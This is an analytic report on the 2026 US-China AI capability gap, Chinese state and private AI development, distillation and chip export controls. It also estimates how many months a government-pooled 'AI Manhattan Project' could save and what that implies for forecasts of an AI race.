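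"Failure" may be too strong a word for chips in late 2026. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that in June Meituan, a food delivery company, released LongCat 2.0, a model it had trained entirely on Chinese chips. Within weeks it was among the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers rent access to models. This shows that Chinese chips can train a competitive model, but not that they can train a frontier one, because popularity on OpenRouter depends heavily on price.

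### Data centers without enough customers

In 2022 Beijing also launched "East Data, West Computing", a program that directs data centers to eight hubs, several of them in western provinces with cheap land and electricity. Local governments and state companies then rushed to build AI data centers.

Many of these data centers found few customers. In early 2025, Chinese media reported that as much as 80 percent of new computing capacity was unused, and in July Reuters reported that data centers in western China were running at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity. These are estimates from people in the industry, and demand for AI has grown quickly since, so less capacity is probably idle now.

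The idle capacity had several causes. Distant data centers suit work that can wait, such as training, but not chatbots, which have to reply at once. Some operators had little experience and bought chips from several makers, which were hard to use together. Officials got credit for building data centers whether or not anyone used them, much as they did for announcing guidance funds. The state had added a lot of computing power on paper, but it was not the kind that China's leading AI companies wanted, and they were renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

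### The gap between American and Chinese models

The test of all this support is the quality of the models, which the research group Epoch AI measures by combining scores on many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

For example, DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 144.6 when it came out on December 1, 2025. Google had reached 144.0 with Gemini 2.5 Pro that March, and OpenAI had reached 146.8 with o3 in April, so V3.2 was about eight months behind. Each score has a margin of error of several points, which could shift that estimate by a few months.

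The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI found that they had trailed closed models by an average of four months since January 2026.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found open models four to seven months behind in their ability to carry out cyberattacks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

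| Period | Models compared | Measured by | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2025 | Best Chinese and best American | Epoch AI | 7 months on average |
| January–May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed | Epoch AI | 4 months on average |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | CAISI | About 8 months |
| Mid-2026 | Two Chinese open models and closed models, cyberattack tasks | UK AISI | 4 to 7 months |

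The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. It scored 96 or 97 percent on three mathematics tests, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 99 or 100. But on a programming test that CAISI keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it could not pick the ones where DeepSeek did worst.

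CAISI also rates the models on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, which gives it about 14 times the odds. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

The same disagreement arose in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it behind only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) noted that it beat Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on another ranking. By these rankings, the gap with U.S. models was a month or two.

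A week later, the British and American government testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in a web browser's software, Kimi K3 never took full control, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison measures ability, not willingness to carry out attacks. It covers only cyberattacks, and American companies may have put more work into that skill.

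Newspapers often give the US-China AI gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) put it at 6 percent in June 2026, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at 3 percent in October. These percentages are less useful than estimates in months, because a gap of a few points on a test where every model scores above 90 can hide a large difference on harder work.

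The gap between public American and Chinese models therefore probably stayed at four to eight months for most of 2026. It narrowed somewhat on several measures, but Chinese models have not overtaken American ones. The companies don't release everything they build, so the real gap could be larger.

### Why the gap is so small

A seven-month gap is surprisingly small, given how much less computing power Chinese companies have. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as Zhipu and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If effective compute at the frontier grows threefold a year, a company with a tenth of the frontier's effective compute should be about 25 months behind. A seven-month gap corresponds to only about a 1.9-fold difference in effective compute.

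On these numbers, something makes up for a factor of about five, or about 2.6 if effective compute grows tenfold a year instead. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's spending includes serving its customers, and because Alibaba and ByteDance are much richer than Zhipu or MiniMax. But it does show roughly how much the rival explanations need to account for.

State support is a weak explanation for how far China's leading laboratories have gotten in AI with a tenth of the computing power. They got close to the frontier mostly with private money and, until recently, mostly with American chips. The state did educate their researchers and expand the electricity supply, but that would have helped every technology, so it doesn't explain their progress in AI specifically.

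Private competition is a better explanation. Gul lists more than a dozen Chinese companies with their own families of models, and points out that China can stay near the frontier even if one or two of them fail. Competition on price rewards efficiency. CAISI found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, although it had found DeepSeek's earlier models behind on cost. But competition also spreads scarce chips among many companies, which leaves fewer for the largest training runs and offsets some of the benefit.

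Publication helps every follower. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1 used about a tenth of o1's training compute, though the figure for o1 is a guess. American companies copy too, including from the methods that DeepSeek publishes. Even a company that knew exactly how a new model worked might need three months to train its own version, and by then the leader would have moved on.

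### Training on American models' outputs

A follower can also learn directly from the leader's model through distillation, in which a developer puts questions to a stronger model and trains its own on the answers. American officials treat this as the main explanation for China's progress. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an "industrial scale". Anthropic had earlier accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026).

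Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July, Reuters reported in November. They have a point, because American companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller ones. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors. One American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and both sides have an obvious interest in their answer.

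The technical evidence suggests that distillation has a large but limited effect. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens (pieces of text) are enough to distill R1 into a smaller model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. When DeepSeek distilled R1, which uses 37 billion parameters at a time, into a model with 7 billion, the smaller model kept most of R1's skill at mathematics (93 percent on one test, against 97) but much less of its scientific knowledge (49 percent, against 72). Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by a factor of several but doesn't close it.

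If distillation triples a company's effective compute in a field where effective compute grows threefold a year, it saves the company 12 months. A Chinese laboratory that is seven months behind with distillation would be 19 months behind without it. This could account for much of the missing factor of five. But the tripling from distillation is a guess, and the benefit is probably smaller for the long tasks that models now learn by trial and error.

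Distilled models also tend to do better on familiar benchmarks than on new tasks, which would fit Kimi K3's high rankings and weak results on cyberattacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* makes this connection. The pattern at most suggests distillation, since a company could also produce it by choosing training data with the benchmarks in mind.

Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, by a commentator who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories, criticizes people in Washington for talking as if the whole country did what three companies are accused of. The September advisory has since named six, which is still a minority of the companies Gul lists but includes some of the most important.

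*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026), a post about whether American companies could risk slowing down, separates the abilities that Chinese companies develop at home from those they get from the United States, including through smuggled chips and distilled models. If much of their ability comes from the United States, an American slowdown would slow China as well, and China would find it much harder to take the lead than to stay close behind.

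### Export controls

American restrictions on chip sales both hold Chinese developers back and push them to find substitutes. They are the main reason Chinese companies have so little computing power, and Epoch AI thinks they make it unlikely that the gap will narrow much in the next two or three years. The restrictions also gave Huawei and SMIC customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia, which probably helped Chinese chip makers more than some of the state's own money did. Developers who can't buy more chips also have a strong reason to build models that need fewer. Zhipu says its GLM-5.4, released on November 23, 2026, has 750 billion parameters but matches models three or four times as large.

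On November 19, the United States began requiring licenses for large amounts of computing power that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) describes the effects, citing people familiar with the companies' plans. Zhipu had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month. Better American defenses against distillation had already delayed it, and the new rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot expects its major releases to come a year or more apart, instead of six months, if it loses overseas computing power entirely.

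If the gap widens in 2027, it will be difficult to separate the effect of the chip rule from that of the defenses against distillation, because they arrived together. Moonshot, one of China's best laboratories, expects losing its overseas Nvidia chips to delay it by at least six months per generation, nearly as much as the average gap. If Chinese chips were a close substitute, the delay would be only weeks. State funding for chips would help Chinese models most by shortening the delay Moonshot expects, but much of this depends on lithography machines that the government itself did not expect to produce working chips before 2028.

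## How much computing power a national AI project could add

In July 2025, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run the US government could make possible by pooling rival companies' chips and spending on the scale of the Moon program, and how much earlier than expected that run would happen. Private companies have since spent more than the estimate assumed, so a national project would now mostly rearrange existing computing power. At current rates of progress, this would save roughly four to seven months, minus any time lost to the merger.

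### Epoch AI's estimate

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) imagine a US government project that takes over private companies' AI chips and spends as large a share of the economy as the Manhattan Project or the space program did at its peak. The Manhattan Project's share, 0.4 percent of output, would be about $122 billion a year today. For the space program they use NASA's whole budget, which was 0.8 percent of output, or $244 billion a year today.

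They measure computing power in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars. Their first calculation asks what $244 billion a year would buy in three years:

1. Hardware takes 80 percent of the money, or $195 billion a year.
2. Each dollar buys about 44 billion operations per second, in the low-precision arithmetic that suits AI training.
3. Chips improve by 30 percent a year for the same price, so three years of purchases equal about four times the first year's.
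4. The chips train one model for 100 days at 40 percent of their top speed.

The first calculation gives about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. The second starts from the hardware American companies were going to buy anyway. They already had $99 billion of AI hardware, and on existing trends they would add about $230 billion a year. By the end of 2027 this would come to 27 million H100-equivalents, enough for about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. The headline figure of 2 × 10²⁹ lies between the two results.

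A run of that size would have been 500 times larger than the largest known at the time, which trained xAI's Grok 3. Epoch AI had earlier found that training compute growing fourfold a year could reach 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of the decade. A project that reached that level by the end of 2027 would therefore be about two years ahead of that projection.

Berg and Ho's estimate is smaller if the government only merges the companies' computing resources. The largest project would then have four to five times as much computing power as before, which they equate to about one year of progress.

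They estimate that the full project would need 7.4 gigawatts of electricity, more than New York City uses on average, and think the government could secure it without much trouble. Companies had already planned 8.8 gigawatts of new gas plants for 2027, and the Defense Production Act lets the president prioritize some orders over others.

But 7.4 gigawatts is probably too low. The calculation assumes that chips run at 40 percent of top speed and appears to cut their power use in proportion, but a chip waiting for data still draws much of its full power. Without that cut, the figure is 18.5 gigawatts. OpenAI's data centers also suggest a higher number. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that they had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At that ratio, and with chips becoming 40 percent more efficient each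 year, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 15 gigawatts at the end of 2027.

Berg and Ho list other reasons for doubt. A government might start such a project because of a war over Taiwan, which would cut off much of the chip supply. The government's own purchases would push up chip prices. Developers also have to do some steps in order, testing a method at several smaller scales before they risk a huge run on it. Berg and Ho suggest that such steps help explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected.

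### Private companies already outspend the Moon program

| | Spending per year | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak, in today's terms | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA at its peak, in today's terms | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, 2026 | $720–740 billion | Over 2% |
| All AI data centers and chips, 2026 | Nearly $1 trillion | About 3% |

The third row comes from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which adds up the four companies' own forecasts of their capital spending. In July, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure* (Morales, 2026) reported a similar total for the year. The four companies are therefore spending about three times the Apollo benchmark and six times the Manhattan one. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

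This total overstates private spending on AI somewhat. Only about 65 percent of Amazon's capital spending in the third quarter went to its cloud business, and the rest includes warehouses. Some of the data centers are also abroad. But the total leaves out other big builders, such as Oracle and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The last row of the table, from Epoch AI, covers the whole world.

The number of chips has also overtaken the estimate. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, two-thirds of them in 2025. The computing power of new chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. At that rate the world will have more than 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, about twice what Berg and Ho expected an American project to hold by the end of 2027. OpenAI alone would have about 28 million by the end of 2027 if it kept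 quadrupling its computing power each year, as it did in 2024 and 2025. Its forecast of its power capacity implies somewhat slower growth, to perhaps 20 million.

So several companies have largely carried out the mobilization that Berg and Ho imagined, without a government project. An extra $244 billion a year from the government would raise the four companies' spending by a third. If that also raised the leading developer's effective compute by a third, the gain would equal less than six weeks of growth at the rates discussed below.

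Even the six-week estimate depends on suppliers being able to fill the orders. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late, and Epoch AI reported in May that the price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 percent this year.

State money would matter more if private money ran out, which is possible. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after investment, fell 70 percent in a year to $62 billion. Amazon, Google and Meta each had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. A government that kept buying computing power through a crash could preserve several months of progress that the country would otherwise lose.

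### Training runs have grown much more slowly than budgets

The largest training run with a known size is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, according to Epoch AI. Newer models probably used more, but their developers don't say how much. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes researcher Ryan Greenblatt's guess of about 10²⁷ for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Vladimir Nesov, in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest runs of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10²⁷. The run Berg and Ho described for the end of 2027 would be more than 150 times larger. Nesov expects companies to reach that size only in 2031.

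Companies could already train much larger models than they do. The largest known data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. In 100 days at 40 percent of top speed, it could perform about 10²⁸ operations, eight times Nesov's estimate for the largest training run this year. The number of chips one owner has in one place is therefore not the only limit on the size of a training run.

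Developers also need their chips for experiments and for serving customers, and a bigger training run is worth the money only if the method is good enough. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller rivals. Fresh training data is also limited. Nesov estimates that the largest model of 2028 could use about 4.5 times as much as it will have, and that the shortage will be worse in 2031. A national project that trained a 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP model early would face the same shortage sooner.

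A national project would now also have trouble meeting Berg and Ho's date. They assumed three years of purchases, and a data center that uses a gigawatt takes about two years to build. A project that began in December 2026 would have to link many existing sites for any training run before late 2028.

### Converting computing power into months

Berg and Ho's estimate that pooling compute would save "about a year" counts only growth in training compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year (*g*), a 4.5-fold increase (*k*) saves log *k* / log *g* years, which is ln 4.5 / ln 4, or 13 months. But better algorithms and data also increase effective compute. If they triple it each year, *g* is 12 and the time saved falls to ln 4.5 / ln 12, or just over seven months.

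Both growth rates may be higher now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in training compute at about fivefold a year, the same rate as Epoch AI's dashboard, and progress in algorithms at two- to sixfold. Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely:

- Gundlach and colleagues, in *The Price of Progress* (2025), found about threefold a year. They measured how fast the price of a given benchmark score fell and then removed the part that came from cheaper hardware and from competition. This is a measure of the cost of running models, not of training them.
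- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sets that figure beside two others, from Epoch AI and from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, and all three come to about three- or fourfold.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used families of models trained in the same way at different sizes to work out how much extra compute improves a model. It credited the rest of the frontier's progress to software, and got about sixfold a year, with a range from no progress to fiftyfold.
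- Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate is between two- and fiftyfold.

The pooling factor also needs updating. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's 0.62 million. Together they had 6.1 million, or 3.5 times as much as OpenAI alone. The estimate for DeepMind is very uncertain, and if its true figure were at the top of Epoch AI's range, pooling would give the leader only 2.8 times more. (A Chinese project would have far less to pool, since a large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of Colossus 2's capacity.)

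| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly progress in algorithms and data | Months saved by 4.5-fold pooling | Months saved by 3.5-fold pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | None | 13.0 | 10.8 |
| 4× | 3× | 7.3 | 6.1 |
| 5× | 3× | 6.7 | 5.6 |
| 5× | 6× | 5.3 | 4.4 |
| 5× | 10× | 4.6 | 3.8 |

A merger yields no speed-up if it stops work for more than about seven months by the older figures, or four to six months by the newer ones. Slower work can also cancel the gain, because a year at half speed loses six months of progress.

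The other one-time gains shrink too. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the speed-up implied by Yang and Liu's estimate falls from nearly four months to about six weeks.

### What the conversion leaves out

The formula treats computing power and algorithms as separate, but developers find better algorithms by running experiments on chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments rather than to final training runs. More chips for experiments could therefore speed up the search for better algorithms, which would raise *g*.

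Greenblatt estimates that making Anthropic's researchers four times as productive would make overall progress only about 1.75 times as fast, because limited computing power would hold them back. If chips are that much of a bottleneck, pooling them could help research a great deal. Suppose pooling doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, so that algorithms improved ninefold a year instead of threefold. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the project would gain about five extra months of progress each year. But companies may already get much of this benefit. If methods leak between laboratories within months, each company already learns from the others' experiments, and pooling would only remove duplicate experiments.

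Some algorithms also help more at larger scales. According to Epoch AI's account of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in a small training run and 26 times less in a run 30 times larger. Some of the progress that researchers credit to algorithms may therefore come from larger runs. In that case, the two growth rates in the table partly overlap, and pooling is worth somewhat more than the lower rows show.

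A project could also redirect chips that serve customers. OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 to run its products. Moving all of that to research would save about three more months, but it would also end the product revenue that pays for new chips.

About 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running worldwide at the end of 2025. Even if a government had put every one of them on research, it would have had only about 18 times OpenAI's research computing, which equals 13 months of growth at 15-fold a year.

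Pooling will probably save more time in a few years, when training compute may be growing more slowly. Epoch AI expects that the leading laboratories could soon be using most of the world's AI chips, after which their computing power could grow only as fast as chip production. Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Nesov's estimates imply that the compute used in the largest runs will grow only about 2.2-fold a year between 2028 and 2031. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a 3.5-fold gain in computing power would then save eight months.

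### One project or several

People who favor a merger expect it to bring extra chips and end duplicate work. They also think it could put the strongest researchers on one team and stop the companies from bidding against one another for chips and staff.

Opponents reply that how well a laboratory uses its chips matters as much as how many it has. Some evidence supports this. At the end of 2025 Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power and was one of its closest rivals, while Meta had nearly as much as Anthropic and was still trying to catch up. Progress depends on thousands of small decisions, such as whom to hire, which experiments get chips and when to abandon a failing run. When several companies compete, the best-run one sets the pace of progress at the frontier. A merged project would have one management team, which is unlikely to be as good as the best of five and would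 probably have to get officials' approval for more decisions.

Whether that drawback outweighs the extra chips depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Suppose they improve threefold a year under competition but only twofold in a merged project. The merged project's 3.5-fold advantage in compute would then last about three years. If the rates were tenfold and threefold, it would last about one year. A merger therefore makes more sense in a short race that depends mainly on scale than in one that depends on new ideas, as long as the merger doesn't take many months to set up.

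Even without a merger, the market already moves chips to companies that can use them. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay a direct competitor up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. A government could rent chips on a larger scale for whichever laboratory is ahead. At $50,000 per H100-equivalent per year, the highest price that deal implies, giving OpenAI as much computing power as all five laboratories had at the end of 2025 would cost about $220 billion a year, nearly the Apollo benchmark. Renting would avoid the delay of combining five companies, but the other four would have to give up the chips they were using, and officials would have to pick the right company.

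## What the evidence implies for forecasts of an AI race

In most forecasts of an AI race, a government takes charge at some point. The evidence suggests that this would bring a given capability forward by months rather than years, and not at all if a merger went badly. The shortest forecasts of late 2026 rest on AI speeding up its own development rather than on state action. Mobilization could still change a race, because a country that fears its rival is mobilizing may speed up even if it is wrong.

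### What the scenarios assume

The most influential prediction comes from *The Project*, a chapter of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He predicts that "by 27/28 we'll get some form of government AGI project". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people.) He expects the leading laboratories to merge "voluntarily", Congress to "appropriate trillions for chips and power", and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He thinks the laboratories might stay formally private and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing does.

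Aschenbrenner argues mainly that private companies cannot stop Chinese spies from stealing their models, and that their chief executives should not command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. Those reasons would hold even if the project saved no time. Aschenbrenner does claim that "the trillion-dollar cluster will be built in record-speed", but also expects the government to be late and clumsy, and recalls that the physicist Leo Szilard blamed slow officials for delaying the atomic bomb by at least a year. Aschenbrenner thinks it likely that the Chinese government will have "launched a formidable AGI effort" by then.

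In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI its top recommendation, MeriTalk reported. The commission also wanted the Pentagon to give the project priority over other orders. The proposal included few details on how the program would work. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that "it's critical for the United States to be the first mover" and that the government would need contracts with AI companies, but that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". The Obsolete Newsletter, written by a freelance journalist, criticized the commission for calling for a militarized race on "threadbare evidence".

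*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which China falls behind for lack of chips and responds in 2026 by sending all the new chips it makes or smuggles to a single "Centralized Development Zone". According to the summary, the zone holds "10% of the world's AI-relevant compute", about as much as one top American laboratory. The leading American company, which the scenario calls OpenBrain, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals.

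The American government acts later. In one of the scenario's two endings, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the trailing companies' AGI projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20 to 50 percent. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, this 2.5-fold increase equals about four months of growth. In this ending the country uses its larger lead to slow down and make its AI safer, so the extra computing power is partly a way to allow more caution.

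*AI 2027* is a scenario, and its team says that 2027 was the single most likely year in their forecasts but that their median dates were later. The predictions that have come due can still be fairly checked. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo 2026) found that measured progress ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace, a figure later raised to about 75 percent. The scenario was about right on the size of the leading American laboratory, since OpenAI had roughly 11 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. No Chinese equivalent of that size is publicly known. A tenth of the world's total at the end of 2026 would be about 5 million H100-equivalents, about 50 times the capacity of the large Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia.

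### What shortened the forecasts in November 2026

The same group, the AI Futures Project, sharply shortened its forecasts on November 10, 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. They mean a system that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers. They give AI a 35 to 65 percent chance of outperforming top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

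The main evidence for the update is a study of Anthropic by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI. METR spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article about the update. It combined many test results into one score, which rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year since, or 1.9 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is 0.72, so on that guess AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

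Lifland and colleagues list six forecasting methods, which extrapolate trends such as the quality of AI's research judgment, the productivity gains that staff report and the share of research tasks that AI can do. Government policy is not an input to any of them. It enters only through the forecast's condition, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added inputs that were also commercial or technical, namely the revenue of AI companies and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers.

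A forecaster might leave the state out because the two effects differ so much in size. At 1.7 times the old pace, the company does in a year what used to take about 20 months, so it gains more than eight months every year. Pooling the chips of the American laboratories would save four to seven months once, and that saving shrinks as progress speeds up. If effective compute was growing 15-fold a year, pooling 3.5 times as much computing power would save five and a half months. If the whole process then ran 1.7 times as fast, the same pooling would save a little over three.

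The 1.9 figure is uncertain. METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 when it changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, and it removed its evidence about training compute from the public version of the report. Other forecasters are more cautious about the conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 slightly below one half. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, accepts much of METR's report but argues that it covers only AI research, and that an AI that excels there might still need data from other fields to match their experts. The disagreement is about AI and research, and neither side's argument relies on a government program.

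### The assumptions against the evidence

| Assumption about the state | Best evidence | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Merging the American laboratories gives a large boost (Aschenbrenner) | Pooling saves about 4 to 7 months at current rates, or 7 to 13 if algorithms improve slowly, minus time lost to the merger | Speed-up too large |
| Only a government can fund the biggest clusters (the usual reading of Aschenbrenner's trillions) | Private companies already account for most of the nearly $1 trillion spent on AI hardware in 2026 | State's role too large |
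| A Manhattan Project would work for AI (the commission) | The bomb had almost no private investment to displace | Speed-up too large |
| China concentrates its chips in one zone (*AI 2027*) | State-backed data centers are scattered, and many stood partly idle in 2025 | Too much centralization so far |
| China mounts a formidable state effort (Aschenbrenner) | China scores low on Ding's measure of integration, and its leading laboratories mostly grew on private money | State's role too large, but not the strength of the competition |
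| State action adds no speed (the AI Futures update) | A one-time gain of a few months is possible | Dates slightly too late if a state mobilizes smoothly |

Most of the errors overstate how much the state speeds up progress. The evidence in the table varies in quality. The estimate of months saved by pooling comes from a formula, and the finding about Chinese laboratories comes from only five companies. The second row is the best supported, because the money has already been spent and a government would have to add to it.

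The last row is evidence in the other direction, because a forecast that leaves out governments also leaves out chip export controls, which have held Chinese laboratories back. Anthropic published two scenarios for 2028 that differ in whether the United States protects its advantage in chips, and argued that the controls have been very successful. Anthropic competes with the companies the controls restrict, but the evidence on Chinese computing power supports its main point. The clearest effect a government has had on the race so far is to slow a rival country.

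### An illustrative two-country race

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose one country would reach some capability six months before another, and mobilization can move a country's date by anything from three months later, if a merger goes badly, to 12 months earlier. The lead is then six months plus the leader's gain minus the follower's gain.

In the version with leaks, half of any gain also reaches the other country, for example because its researchers learn how a new method works. Losses from a bad merger do not leak. If the leader alone mobilizes and gains 12 months, the follower gains six, and the lead grows to 12 months instead of 18.

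| Who mobilizes | Lead in months, no leaks | Lead in months, half of gains leak | Lead if each program gains 4 months, no leaks | The same, half of gains leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Leader only | 3 to 18 | 3 to 12 | 10 | 8 |
| Follower only | −6 to 9 | 0 to 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Both | −9 to 21 | −3 to 15 | 6 | 6 |

A negative number means the follower has overtaken the leader. Without leaks, a follower that mobilizes alone takes the lead only if it gains more than six months. That would be about as much as the United States could gain by pooling all its leading laboratories, and China has far fewer chips to pool. With leaks, a follower that mobilizes alone can at best catch up with the leader.

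When both countries mobilize and gain equally, the lead doesn't change, but both reach the capability sooner and have less time to make the technology safe. If each gains four months and nothing leaks, the capability arrives four months earlier. If leaks also give each country two months from the other, it arrives six months earlier.

Leaks also reduce the reward for mobilizing. In the four-month case, a leader that acts alone adds two months to its lead instead of four if half the gain leaks. Public research seems to spill over to other countries, but half is a guess, and the right share depends on the program. A country that pools chips and power plants keeps nearly all of the benefit, since its rival would still have to build its own data centers. A country that spends on finding better training methods may lose more than half, especially if its rival can steal the methods or train on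 the resulting model's answers.

The example assumes the two gains are independent, but they may not be. If both countries discover the same method, the leak adds nothing, and the speed-up is smaller than the table implies. A leader that mobilizes may also tighten its security, which reduces leaks but slows its own researchers.

### Believing that the rival has mobilized

With the same numbers, a mistaken belief can start a race. If the leader is six months ahead and thinks a national program will gain the follower 10 months, it expects to fall four months behind, and a program of its own that gains four months seems like the minimum response. If the follower's program actually gains only one month, the leader would still have been five months ahead without responding. But the follower now sees the leader mobilizing and has a good reason to try harder.

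Overestimates of a rival's progress have spurred government research before. Many of the physicists who pressed for an atomic bomb feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German project was nowhere near a weapon, but the Manhattan Project continued. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor, and Congress cited it as one reason to spend more on research. By 1961 satellite photographs showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range missiles, fewer than the United States had. Europe's and Britain's responses to Japan's Fifth Generation project followed the same pattern.

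A belief of this kind can also be correct. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission and wrote to Stalin that the United States must be building a bomb. He was right, but his evidence was only the absence of publications, and the Soviet government might have drawn the same conclusion from less reliable hints.

American policy has often assumed that China's military-civil fusion works. In May 2020 President Trump barred entry to many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions supporting fusion, and the Pentagon's list of Chinese companies linked to it rests on the same assumption. If fusion transfers less technology than officials think, the entry ban deprives American laboratories of some skilled people for little gain in security, but that loss may be justified if fusion transfers as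 much as they fear. The low integration score suggests that it transfers less, though the score can't rule out transfers that leave no public record.

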